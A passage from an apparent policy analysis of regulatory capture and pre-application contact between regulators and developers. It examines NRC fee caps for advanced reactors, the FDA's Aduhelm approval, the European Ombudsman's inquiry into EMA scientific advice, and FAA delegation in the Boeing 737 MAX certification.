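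A developer's own costs are usually larger than the NRC's bill. NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, reported spending more than $500 million and over two million hours of labour to prepare the information for its design certification application, which the NRC finished reviewing for safety in 2020. That is about 22 hours of NuScale's time for each hour that the NRC now allows for reviewing a new design. The comparison is rough, because NuScale would have needed to do much of the engineering anyway. Even the full $33.6 million cap is less than 7% of what NuScale spent, so halving the NRC's rate does little to reduce the total cost of bringing out a reactor.

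### The same bill for a small firm and a large one

Developers also bear the cost of writing white papers and answering the reviewers' questions during early engagement. Suppose a developer spends three hours for every NRC hour, at $150 an hour. Its 18,000 hours would cost $2.7 million. Including the NRC's discounted bill, the total for the three years would be about $3.6 million.

For a company with $2 billion to spend, that is about 0.2% of its money. For a start-up that has raised $20 million, it is 18%, and would be 24% without the discount. Even with the discount, the start-up spends a far larger share of its money than its rival for the same advice.

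The advice may also be worth more to the start-up. If early work shortened the formal review by the six months that the NRC's 2021 draft proposed, a start-up spending $1 million a month on salaries and rent would save $6 million, well above the $3.6 million it paid. But it needs the $3.6 million first, when it may have trouble convincing investors that it will ever get a licence.

The burden of a bill depends on the size of the reactor as well as the size of the firm. A bill of $924,000 adds $616 per kilowatt of capacity to a single 1.5-megawatt reactor, but only 84 cents per kilowatt to a conventional 1,100-megawatt unit. The maker of the small reactor can reduce the difference by selling hundreds of copies, but it has to pay the bill before it sells the first. Some commenters on the 2026 rule objected that the caps on formal reviews didn't distinguish between microreactors and large plants.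 The NRC answered that it expected to set lower individual caps for simpler designs.

The NRC reduces annual fees for some small licensees, at a cost of $10.4 million in 2026. But the reduced hourly rate depends on the reactor, so a large industrial company with an advanced design pays the same $154 an hour as a company with 12 employees.

### Who should pay

The case for charging developers starts from a 1952 law that encourages federal agencies to recover the cost of services they provide to identifiable recipients. A developer that hopes to make money from a licence is clearly such a recipient. If taxpayers paid instead, they would be subsidising its private business, including designs that nobody ever builds. Charging fees also discourages companies from sending half-finished documents and using NRC staff as free consultants.

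The weakness of this argument is that the developer often isn't the only one to benefit. When the first firm with a new kind of fuel pays the NRC to work out how to assess it, later firms can use much of the answer without paying. Suppose the NRC spends 2,000 of the 6,000 hours settling such a question, and four competitors later rely on the result. At the reduced rate, the first firm has spent $308,000 on something that five firms needed. The public also gains from a safe and useful reactor, or from a well-founded refusal of an unsafe one.

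Two groups that favour advanced reactors, the Breakthrough Institute and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, supported the ADVANCE Act. The Alliance had argued in *Unlocking Advanced Nuclear Innovation* (2021) for more public funding of the NRC's work on such reactors. Broad eligibility serves that goal because it covers more designs and leads to fewer disputes over who qualifies. If the goal is to reduce incumbent advantage, however, it spends public money on firms that don't need it. A discount for small companies, or a block of free hours for every first-time applicant, would do more for competition per dollar.

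A 2018 federal law also authorised grants towards NRC fees, including those for pre-application work, and the ADVANCE Act authorised prizes that would repay the regulatory costs of certain first movers if Congress provided the money. The Department of Energy has given a few companies much more support. In 2014 it agreed to give NuScale up to $217 million in matching funds, and in 2020 it chose TerraPower and X-energy for a programme that shares the cost of building demonstration reactors.

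Cost-sharing makes entry easier for the firms that receive it and may make it harder for everyone else. A company needs its own money to qualify for matching funds, and receiving them makes it more attractive to other investors. Unsubsidised rivals still have to pay for early engagement themselves.

### Deadlines and fee caps

A 2025 executive order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and at most a year to decide on any application to keep an existing one running. It also requires the agency to enforce these deadlines by capping its fees. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the ADVANCE Act had already set a 25-month limit for certain applications, counted from the date the NRC formally accepts them.

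The NRC's cost caps apply to formal reviews from 1 October 2026. If a review costs more than its cap, the NRC can't charge the excess to the applicant or to other licence holders unless the applicant caused it. The NRC had not yet set binding deadlines for final decisions as of 1 December 2026, when its schedules page still left them to a future rule. For now, it aims to complete the safety evaluation of a new reactor within 18 months.

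The order gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish all its new rules. In March, officials expected to meet that deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) showed about half the rules finishing in 2027, including the main one on reactor licensing. The NRC completed a rule on contested hearings in October. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that hearings will start while staff are still reviewing the application, and that most should finish in about a year.

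The NRC deliberately set no cap on fees for pre-application work, reasoning that voluntary engagement benefits from flexibility. The rule also lets the NRC set an individual applicant's cap below the general one, and the NRC expects to do so for applicants that engaged effectively beforehand. A developer can therefore pay uncapped hourly fees early to reduce its later maximum bill. This is sensible if the early work saves review time, but it also gives an advantage to firms that can afford that work.

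Capping what the NRC can bill for a review could also shift work to the period before the cap applies, because the NRC has a reason to settle as much as possible while it can still bill for every hour. The cap starts only when the NRC accepts a complete application. Some commenters wanted it to start at submission, but the NRC refused because it can't judge how much work an application needs until it has a complete one.

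Some commenters also warned that the caps would make staff reluctant to take on work that might exceed them, and would give applicants a reason to slow their dealings with the agency. The NRC disagreed, arguing that caps would push reviewers to find serious safety problems early. Both effects are possible, and the caps are too new for anyone to have measured either. The closest evidence comes from FDA deadlines, and researchers still disagree about whether those led to more dangerous approvals.

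The cap can rise if the applicant causes a substantial delay or much more work through something a diligent applicant could have controlled. This exception protects the NRC from paying for careless applications. But it will probably cost newcomers more, because a company filing its first application is more likely to make expensive mistakes than one that has been through the process.

### Who the incumbent is

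Incumbents in medicine are easy to identify because they are large companies with many approved drugs. Many firms seeking approval for advanced reactors are start-ups, and none has a fleet of advanced reactors in commercial operation, so it isn't obvious whom the NRC would be favouring.

One group of incumbents, the owners of the 95 operating reactors, knows the NRC well and pays most of its fees. These owners might not want cheap new competitors, but they are also the most likely buyers of new reactors, so they don't clearly gain from keeping developers out. Stigler's theory would predict that they resist subsidies they have to fund. The comment about the discount is consistent with that, but one comment is very little evidence.

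The 2026 rule gives existing licensees one definite advantage. Its fee caps cover topical reports from companies that hold a licence or have an application under review, but not those from pre-applicants or companies that only design reactors. Some commenters asked the NRC to remove the distinction, but it declined, citing the wording of the 2019 law and the value of keeping early engagement flexible. A start-up's bill for a report therefore has no upper limit, though it may still pay less because it can often get the lower hourly rate.

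The more important incumbents may be the start-ups that began early and raised the most money. They have already paid for years of advice, and the staff who will review their applications know their designs. Federal awards have strengthened some of them. A rule that the NRC finalised in 2026 could add to their advantage, because it lets applicants rely on earlier authorisations of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. A developer whose demonstration reactor has worked safely deserves some credit for that, but it also gets a shorter route to a commercial licence than a competitor with an equally good design and no place in a government programme.

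Under Carpenter's model of a neutral regulator, much of this advantage would arise without any favouritism, because staff are more certain about a design they have studied for years. Favouritism would be evident only if richer firms still did better than poorer ones whose designs the NRC knew equally well.

### "Coziness" and the Oklo refusal

Critics have long accused the NRC of being too close to industry. Congress created the agency in the 1970s by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In December 1987 a House subcommittee published an investigative report, *NRC Coziness with Industry*, which concluded that the agency had failed to keep the nuclear industry at arm's length.

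That report concerned the NRC's dealings with an established industry, mostly utilities that owned large plants. It is a reason to take capture seriously at this agency, but it can't show that advising a developer makes a reviewer lenient later. Congressional investigators also look for failures, so we can't use the report to estimate how often the NRC stood up to a utility.

The experience of Oklo, a Californian start-up, looks like evidence against capture. Oklo began talking to the NRC in 2016 about a very small reactor called Aurora, and in March 2020 it applied for a licence to build and operate one in Idaho. The NRC denied the application in January 2022 because Oklo hadn't provided enough information about possible accidents and about which systems and components mattered for safety. Oklo could apply again.

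The denial of Oklo's application shows that years of contact don't guarantee approval. It is weaker evidence about reviewer commitment, which should mainly affect borderline cases. Oklo's application doesn't seem to have been borderline, because staff who lack basic information about accidents can't be close to sure that a reactor is safe. The reviewers could also blame the gaps in the application without having to admit that their own advice had been wrong.

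The denial of Oklo's application doesn't contradict the House report either. The NRC could be lenient with utilities it has known for decades and strict with a start-up that has an unfamiliar design, as we would expect if regulation protected incumbents. It could also have become stricter in the 34 years between the report and the denial. Or it might have treated Oklo the same way it would have treated a large company with the same gaps. One refusal isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The NRC doesn't turn away every newcomer, though. Kairos Power, a start-up founded in 2016, received a construction permit for a test reactor in December 2023 after its own period of early engagement.

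The executive order may matter more for reviewer commitment than either episode. Under the order, the NRC's mission includes "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and staff who advise a developer under that instruction may feel that a refusal is partly their own failure. The order also cuts the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose experts examine applications separately from the staff, to the minimum the law requires, and limits its licensing work to issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The committee is one of the few groups that come new to a design that NRC staff may have been discussing for years. The NRC also counts dedicated core review teams among the efficiencies behind its fee caps. If the same team gives the early advice and then conducts the review, it will save time but will have more of its own advice to defend.

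None of this by itself meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. A president can decide that the country needs more reactors, and the NRC says its legal standard for a licence hasn't changed.

Because the NRC bills developers by the hour, it has to record how much time its staff spend on each developer's project. If those records identify individual reviewers, researchers could use them to make the same comparison as with the EMA's evaluators, between those who had advised the developer and those who hadn't. The NRC has reviewed too few advanced reactors for this to work yet, but the number of applications is growing.

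## Inquiries into drug regulators' contacts before an application

Two official inquiries have looked directly at early contact between drug companies and regulators. In the United States, staff of two House committees investigated how the FDA came to approve Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by the American company Biogen, after the approval caused an outcry. The European Ombudsman, who oversees how EU institutions treat the public, examined the EMA's scientific advice in general rather than in response to a scandal or a particular medicine.

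### A stopped trial and a working group

Aduhelm removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Biogen began testing it in two large trials of identical design in 2015. In March 2019 it stopped both because an independent committee had reviewed the early results and thought the trials were unlikely to succeed. Once the remaining data came in, one trial showed that the drug slowed patients' decline, but the other didn't.

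Most of what we know about the next two years comes from *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce. Their 18-month investigation drew on more than 500,000 pages of documents. Two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the data at a conference in Philadelphia with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. Dunn suggested that Biogen request a formal meeting. The FDA later told investigators that such conversations are common because its staff and companies' staff go to the same conferences.

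At the formal meeting in June 2019, the two sides agreed to analyse the data together in a "working group". They soon planned to meet several times a week. From July 2019 to July 2020, while Biogen prepared its application, the committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges:

- at least 45 working group meetings that included both Dunn and Samantha Budd Haeberlein, Biogen's vice president for clinical development
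- seven meetings of other members of the group
- 66 calls and email exchanges among smaller groups of members

(These add up to 118, slightly more than the committees' minimum.) The FDA had no official record of the 66 calls and emails beyond the messages that scheduled them.

The FDA's records of its meetings with Biogen were incomplete. The agency normally writes the minutes itself, but Biogen kept the notes of the working group's meetings and emailed them to the agency, whose staff didn't file all of them. In a guide, the FDA told project managers to record "substantive" calls, but it didn't define the word. The agency has never been able to establish how many exchanges took place.

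### The statisticians, the advisers and the approval

In September 2019, the FDA statistician assigned to the drug told colleagues that the data did not provide substantial evidence that it worked. From about October, the statisticians no longer received invitations to the working group.

Biogen completed its application in July 2020, and the FDA arranged for a committee of outside experts to discuss it on 6 November. The agency and the company normally write separate briefing documents for such a meeting, but this time they wrote one together. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen could see the FDA's responses to its arguments in advance. In October, FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had drafted and move it to the company's part of the document, and Biogen did. The statisticians learned about the joint document only when they received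 a draft, two or three days before their comments were due.

The 11 outside experts weren't persuaded. A later report by the US health department's inspector general, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2025), lists their votes.

| Question to the advisers | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the successful trial strong evidence, viewed on its own? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
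| Does an earlier, smaller trial support it? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Considering all the data, can the successful trial serve as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects amyloid? | 5 | 0 | 6 |

In April 2021, an internal council of FDA experts also reacted unfavourably to a normal approval. Three weeks later, the agency told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval instead. This route requires only that a drug affect a measurable marker "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, with a later trial to confirm the benefit. The marker was amyloid. Nobody had asked the outside advisers or the internal council about this option, and Dunn had told the advisers in November that the FDA was not using amyloid in that way. The FDA had said in its 2018 guidance that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for doing so. The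 agency told the committees that data from three drugs, not all of it available in November, had since linked removing amyloid to a benefit for patients.

The FDA approved Aduhelm on 7 June 2021. The head of its statistics office had dissented, and three of the outside advisers resigned.

### Appropriate but unusual

Soon after the advisers met, the consumer group Public Citizen complained about the collaboration, and the FDA began an internal review in early 2021. The review found no evidence that the contacts before the application were "anything but appropriate in this situation", because FDA policy allows extra effort on diseases that lack good treatments. It also found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects", that managers had dealt with the scientific dispute too late, and that a joint briefing document was a mistake when staff disagreed so much.

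These findings are compatible because FDA policy encouraged staff to work closely with a company on such a disease, and the review identified no limit on how closely.

The internal review wasn't very independent, though. The FDA's Office of Medical Policy carried it out by reading the available documents and interviewing six officials. The office finished the review on 30 May 2021, about a month after its director had backed accelerated approval for Aduhelm.

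After the House investigation, Biogen said it stood by the integrity of its actions. In an internal document, the company had attributed its close contact with the FDA to "a complex dataset", which it thought required a "high-touch engagement strategy with regulators". The House committees recommended that the FDA record all substantive contacts with companies and set rules for joint briefing documents. They also wanted companies to tell the FDA about any concerns their own scientists raised.

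### Did the contact cause the approval?

Parts of this case fit reviewer commitment well. Dunn worked on the data with Biogen for a year, and his office then recommended approval. Aduhelm was also a borderline product, with one successful trial and one failed one, so a slight reluctance to reject it could have changed the decision.

But Dunn's enthusiasm may have come before the meetings. The internal review justified the collaboration partly by citing his view that the successful trial might be "a home run". The committees objected that the FDA had agreed to collaborate before anyone had done the analysis to support that view. If Dunn already believed in the drug in June 2019, that could explain both the unusual number of meetings and the later recommendation.

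Early contact with Biogen didn't persuade everyone involved. The statisticians took part at first and remained opposed. Several senior officials from outside the neuroscience office, including the heads of the FDA's centres for biological products and for cancer, supported accelerated approval. The outside advisers, who had the least contact with Biogen, were sceptical, but we can't directly compare their judgement with the officials' because they voted on different questions from the one the FDA decided.

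The drug's label also complicates the idea that Biogen pressured the agency. The trials had included only people in the early stages of Alzheimer's, but the FDA approved the drug for anyone with the disease. According to Biogen's documents, FDA officials had signalled as early as March 2020 that they might suggest such a broad label. Some of the company's Alzheimer's specialists worried that it would lose credibility by promoting the drug so widely, but Biogen decided not to push back. The FDA reasoned that the drug should bind to amyloid at any stage of the disease, and that patients who started treatment early might fall outside a narrower label as they got worse. A month after the approval, following public criticism, the FDA narrowed the label at Biogen's request.

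FDA officials proposed a broader label than some people at Biogen thought wise. This could reflect reviewer commitment or a sincere medical judgement that turned out to be unpopular. Capture would be hard to prove under Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires evidence that the industry's actions caused the shift. Biogen wanted a close relationship with the agency and expected to make a great deal of money from the drug, but the committees couldn't determine who at the FDA had first recommended the broad label or whether other staff disagreed.

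Aduhelm's commercial failure doesn't settle whether the FDA was wrong. In 2022 Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, limited coverage of the drug to patients in certain studies. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so we may never know whether it works. Lecanemab, another amyloid-removing drug that Biogen helped develop, succeeded in its confirmatory trial in 2022, and the FDA gave it normal approval in 2023. The FDA did the same for a third such drug, donanemab, in 2024. The theory behind the Aduhelm decision therefore looks better now than it did in 2021. But it isn't a safe guide to every drug of this kind, because Roche's gantenerumab, which also targets amyloid, failed in two trials.

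### How unusual was Aduhelm?

Congress spent 18 months investigating Aduhelm because the approval had gone badly. The FDA gets thousands of meeting requests a year, and the ones that lead to a useful drug or a well-founded refusal don't get that kind of investigation. The case shows that the rules allowed FDA staff to meet a company dozens of times without keeping a full record, and to leave out colleagues who disagreed. But because it was chosen for its bad outcome, we can't infer from it how often that happens, or whether products with a lot of early contact turn out worse than products with little.

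HHS OIG reviewed 24 of the 278 drugs that the FDA had approved through the accelerated route, to find out whether other drugs had raised similar concerns. Ten, including Aduhelm, were drugs that interviewees had named as concerning, and it picked the other 14 at random from the rest. It found problems with three drugs, all among the ten that interviewees had named.

That is fairly reassuring, but 14 is a small sample. If one in ten of the remaining approvals had similar problems, a random 14 would still include none about 23% of the time. If one in five had them, the chance would be about 4%. Such problems are therefore unlikely to be very common, but they could easily be more common than the random sample suggests. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) describes the investigation as finding no malfeasance or systemic problems. The inspector general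 did not assess whether the FDA's decisions were right.

The other weakness is that HHS OIG relied on the FDA's files. Aduhelm's file documented 13 meetings with Biogen, only five of them from the year in which the House committees found more than 40. An appendix to the inspector general's report counts eight, compared with 15 for brigatinib, a cancer drug that raised no concerns. By that count, the amount of contact over Aduhelm looks ordinary. Other drugs' files could have similar gaps. About a quarter of the 152 meetings that HHS OIG identified across the 24 drugs were mentioned only in passing, with no minutes or summary.

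Hydroxyprogesterone caproate, one of the two other drugs that raised concerns, was meant to prevent premature birth. It went through three rounds of review before all its reviewers supported approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, and the FDA withdrew it in 2023. The reviewers had been hard to satisfy, so despite the later failure, the approval doesn't look like leniency towards a product they had helped along.

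The approval of eteplirsen, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease, is more relevant to reviewer commitment. In 2016 the FDA's review team concluded that the drug's effect on a muscle protein was too small to justify approval. The head of the agency's drug centre overruled the team, arguing among other things that the company would otherwise lack the money to continue its research. Officials complained that the centre's head had become involved unusually early and had made clear an intention to approve the drug whatever the team concluded. The FDA commissioner found that involvement appropriate and upheld the approval.

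The eteplirsen decision then affected later ones. One reviewer of a similar drug saw no clear evidence that it met the standard, but felt bound by the FDA's earlier approvals. A reviewer can therefore feel committed to a position without having advised the company or taken part in the original decision, and assigning new staff to each product wouldn't do much to prevent that.

HHS OIG recommended that the FDA keep proper records of its meetings with companies, and that a council of senior officials examine certain disputed applications, such as those where reviewers disagreed. The FDA accepted the first recommendation, which HHS OIG marked as implemented in May 2026. The FDA rejected the second, and HHS OIG closed it without any change.

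The FDA objected partly because council members who had advised on a case might be barred from deciding a later appeal. If the agency tries to withdraw a drug and the company appeals, the commissioner can let another official decide the appeal, but only one who took no part in the proposed withdrawal. American law thus already requires a new decision-maker in one part of the process, and the FDA's objection shows that this separation can be awkward when an agency has few people senior enough to decide.

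### The European Ombudsman's inquiry

The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, opened her inquiry in July 2017 on her own initiative. She accepted that early advice could benefit patients and asked how the EMA kept it from influencing the later evaluation. Because she wasn't investigating a medicine that had gone wrong, her findings give a better picture of ordinary practice than the House investigation does. But she didn't compare how advised and unadvised medicines performed after approval, so she couldn't establish whether the advice had made evaluators lenient.

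The European Ombudsman's *Report on the meeting with the European Medicines Agency* describes a first meeting at which her staff raised the idea of a "firewall", meaning that people who evaluate a medicine would generally not have helped prepare its application. The agency was receiving 500 to 600 requests for scientific advice a year. It already used different members of its own staff for advice and evaluation. But the outside experts who do most of the scientific work could have both roles, and about a fifth of the working party that drafts advice also sat on the committee that evaluates medicines.

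In about 10% of evaluations in 2017 and 2018, one of the two lead evaluators had earlier coordinated advice on the same medicine. In one case in each year, both had. These figures may overstate the evaluators' responsibility for the advice as a whole. According to the European Ombudsman's *Report on the second meeting with the European Medicines Agency* (2019), medicines that received advice received it two and a half to three times on average, with different coordinators, so an evaluator might have led only one round.

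### Better trials or kinder evaluators?

The EMA told the European Ombudsman that 15% of developers who followed its advice failed to win approval, compared with 25% of developers overall. It said this was because developers who follow its advice are more likely to run trials that can answer the question. The 25% figure probably comes from earlier years or includes withdrawn applications, since the EMA gave only five negative opinions and 84 positive ones in 2018.

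The figures can't confirm this. Suppose, for example, that 100 medicines come up for approval and 85 of them work. Without advice, ten of the working medicines have trials too poor to show that they work, so the evaluators turn down 25 medicines. With advice, all 85 have good trials, and the evaluators turn down only the 15 that don't work.

Now suppose that only 75 of the 100 medicines work, and that every trial is good enough to show whether its medicine does. A strict evaluator turns down the other 25. An evaluator who helped to design the trials gives ten of them the benefit of the doubt and turns down 15. The failure rate falls from 25% to 15% in both examples, but the ten extra medicines that patients get are useful in the first and useless in the second. As with the figures from Hofer and colleagues, another possible explanation is that companies that follow advice are better run.

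The 10% overlap limits how much of the difference could come from individual evaluators defending their own advice. About two-thirds of applications had received advice, so the overlap affected roughly 15% of the advised ones. Even if evaluators who had given advice never turned anything down, and everyone else turned down 25%, the failure rate among advised applications would fall only to about 21%. If the overlap was about as common in the years that the EMA's figures cover, something else must explain most of the drop to 15%.

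The whole committee could still be lenient, because it formally adopts the advice and later votes on the medicine. Members who didn't write the advice might be reluctant to go against it.

### Are experts too scarce to separate?

The EMA argued that so few people are qualified in some fields that barring anyone from either role could harm public health. It also argued that no single evaluator decides. More than thirty experts discuss each medicine and vote, and the lead evaluators' votes count the same as everyone else's. Nearly all the national regulators and drug industry groups that responded to the Ombudsman's consultation thought the existing safeguards were adequate. Some argued that using the same experts in both roles made the agency more consistent.

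Many academics and civil society groups disagreed. They worried that experts would feel bound by their earlier advice and fear for their reputations if they changed their minds, even when the evidence had changed. The European consumer organisation BEUC accepted that a scarcity of experts might sometimes make separation impossible. In *Shedding Light on EMA Interactions with Companies Before a Medicine Gets Approved* (2019), it asked the EMA to justify each exception publicly. It also wanted the agency to publish minutes once a medicine was approved and to measure how far its advice led to better medicines.

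The critics had the better argument on whether a shortage of experts made the overlap unavoidable. The EMA told the Ombudsman that having coordinated the advice was "not necessarily" a factor when the committee chose lead evaluators. If the committee didn't always check, some experts probably ended up in both roles by chance, even though another qualified expert was available. And if nine evaluations out of ten had no overlap without the EMA trying to avoid it, a deliberate effort could probably have prevented some of the remaining cases.

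The Ombudsman accepted that the committee decides as a group and can and does overrule its two lead evaluators. But these evaluators write the draft reports that everyone else discusses, so they can strongly influence the debate, and a flaw that neither of them mentions may never come up.

The Ombudsman didn't find that any evaluator had been biased. She based her decision of July 2019 on the risk of bias and on how the arrangement looked to the public, and made five suggestions:

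- Separate the people who advise on a medicine from those who evaluate it, as far as possible.
- Take earlier advisory work into account when choosing lead evaluators.
- Make sure that at least one of the two lead evaluators had no prominent role in the advice.
- Record and publish the reasons for any exception.
- Publish a detailed log of the contacts before the application, including the experts' names, with the public report on each approved medicine.

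### What the EMA changed

In January 2019, while the inquiry was under way, the EMA began listing in its assessment reports the topics on which a developer had received advice. After the decision, the EMA said that the Ombudsman's recommendations were in line with its own efforts to be more open. In November 2019 it agreed to introduce a log of scientific advice, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman inquiry strengthens transparency and objectivity of EMA's assessment of new medicines* (2019). Pink Sheet's *EMA Heeds Ombudsman's Advice On Avoiding Perception Of Bias In Drug Evaluations* reports that the agency also made changes so that experts who had advised a company on a drug would not be appointed to evaluate it.

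With about 90 opinions a year and an overlap of 10%, this second change would affect only about nine evaluations annually.

Confidentiality also limits what a log can disclose. During the inquiry, the EMA maintained that the content of its advice had to stay confidential until it had finished evaluating the medicine, after which people could request the documents. Companies and regulators warned that earlier publication would reveal secrets to competitors and discourage developers from asking for advice. The EMA also refused to name the staff who attended early meetings, to protect them from outside pressure.

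Advisers are hardest to separate from evaluators in PRIME, the EMA's scheme for priority medicines. PRIME supports promising treatments for conditions that lack satisfactory ones, and the EMA appoints a lead evaluator years earlier than usual to guide the developer. About half the medicines accepted by 2019 came from small or medium-sized companies or from universities. PRIME therefore reduces incumbent advantage by giving less experienced developers more help, but it also brings them closer to the person who will evaluate their medicine.

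The EMA replied that the early evaluator didn't also have to coordinate the scientific advice, and that its normal safeguards still applied. The scheme's early results don't suggest that it guaranteed success, though they cover only four medicines. One was approved on a fast timetable, two proved too complex for that timetable and moved to the normal one, and the developer of the fourth withdrew.

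The EMA also helps smaller developers in ways that don't bring them closer to their evaluators. It cuts the advice fee by 90% for small and medium-sized companies, and charges nothing for advice on medicines for rare diseases or for children. A separate office explains the rules to smaller developers without discussing the science.

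## Delegated certification at the US Federal Aviation Administration

In American aviation, many of the people who check a new aircraft against the safety rules work for its manufacturer, whereas the experts who evaluate medicines for the EMA may know a company well but don't work for it. The FAA authorises the manufacturers' employees to make findings on its behalf, an arrangement called delegation. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020) reported that four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

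### How delegation works

Federal law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified private individuals, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. Under the older system, the FAA itself appointed each engineer who did this work. Some were company employees and others were consultants who could work for any client, but all dealt regularly with a contact at the agency.

In November 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which took full effect four years later. It lets an approved company run its own unit of certifiers, and a company with enough experience can appoint them with little FAA involvement (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). Boeing chose, paid and supervised the roughly 1,500 certifiers in its unit. Its managers also acted as intermediaries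 between the certifiers and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions those specialists had to answer.

The FAA remains legally responsible for finding that a design is safe, issues the type certificate approving it, and decides which tasks to delegate. The idea was that companies would handle routine, low-risk work while the FAA kept anything new or critical to safety. The FAA can remove a certifier who does the job badly, but it rarely does. In one case under the older system, more than three years passed between the agency's first concerns about an engineer and its refusal to renew the engineer's appointment.

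At an early meeting, an official advises a company and later judges the result. Delegation goes further, because a company employee makes part of the official's judgement. It is therefore an extreme case of closeness between regulator and developer, and a good place to look for the harm that closeness can do. But a certifier's salary depends on the manufacturer, as an auditor's fee did in Gujarat, while an FDA reviewer's salary doesn't depend on the company under review. So even if company certifiers are lenient, officials who give early advice may not be.

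The programme also favours established firms. A manufacturer with its own unit can schedule much of the checking itself, while a start-up without one has to wait for FAA staff or hire outside engineers authorised by the FAA.

### The software on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is an updated version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines sat in a different position and affected its stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018, a false reading triggered it more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed. A false reading also triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

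Democratic staff of the House committee spent 18 months investigating and received about 600,000 pages of records. They found that Boeing had seen signs of trouble years earlier. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds.

In 2013, Boeing employees warned in meeting minutes that describing the MCAS software as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A company certifier concurred. Boeing later told the committee that the team had simply agreed to keep the name, which omits the agreement to describe the software differently to outsiders.

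In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail more powerfully at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual for pilots. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Meanwhile, the FAA increased the share of certification tasks it delegated to Boeing, from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA's Boeing office had about 24 engineers, or one for roughly every 60 company certifiers, and only six of the engineers were senior.

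### What Boeing withheld and what closeness explains

Much of the MCAS story is about missing information, and officials can't be lenient about a flaw they don't know about. It therefore helps to separate the committee's findings by what the FAA knew.

| Problem | What the FAA knew | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow pilot response in the 2012 test | Nothing, as far as the committee could find | Boeing and its certifiers kept it to themselves |
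| The 2016 redesign of MCAS | FAA test pilots knew, but the offices handling training and oversight of Boeing didn't | Boeing failed to update its plans, and FAA offices didn't talk to each other |
| A sensor warning that didn't work on most 737 MAX aircraft | Nothing, while Boeing went on delivering them | Boeing kept it quiet |
| A rudder cable that engine debris could cut | Its specialists objected in writing | Managers overruled them |

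Delegation contributed to the first and third problems because certifiers who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about them. Four certifiers knew about the simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. No rule specifically required them to do so. The faulty warning did break a rule, because the warning was part of the approved design.

Other certifiers spotted two problems that later contributed to the crashes. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft, a certifier asked what would happen if the software activated repeatedly. Colleagues largely dismissed the first concern and made minor adjustments in response to the second, and neither concern reached the FAA.

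This partly supports delegation, since Boeing's own engineers understood the aircraft well enough to ask the right questions. But they lacked an easy way to raise those questions with the regulator. An international team of aviation authorities, which reviewed the case at the FAA's request, found that Boeing's procedures let certifiers contact the agency only for limited technical purposes.

The certifiers may also have been afraid to speak up. In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the certifiers who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former leaders of the 737 MAX programme told the committee that they knew about the survey but didn't regard pressure as a significant problem.

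The inspector general's conclusion was less dramatic than the committee's. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the office found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, but that weaknesses in those processes led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA's guidance didn't adequately cover new technology on an old aircraft, and the agency didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. On this account, the FAA was in one sense too distant from Boeing, because despite extensive contact with the company, it didn't know what Boeing's engineers knew.

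### When managers overruled their engineers

The committee's evidence on closeness is stronger in cases where the FAA knew about a risk and its managers sided with Boeing.

One example is the rudder cable on the 737 MAX, which fragments from an exploding engine could cut. In 1989, such fragments cut the hydraulic lines of a DC-10, and 112 people died in the crash landing. FAA rules require manufacturers to minimise this kind of danger, and in 1997 the agency warned Boeing that it would re-examine the 737's controls if the aircraft got new engines. But in 2016, FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show that the 737 MAX complied without changing the design. At least six specialists refused to agree. An expert panel concluded in January 2017 that the proposal didn't meet the minimum level of safety, and an oversight board backed the panel. Managers certified the aircraft anyway, although by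 the committee's count at least 18 FAA officials had recommended otherwise.

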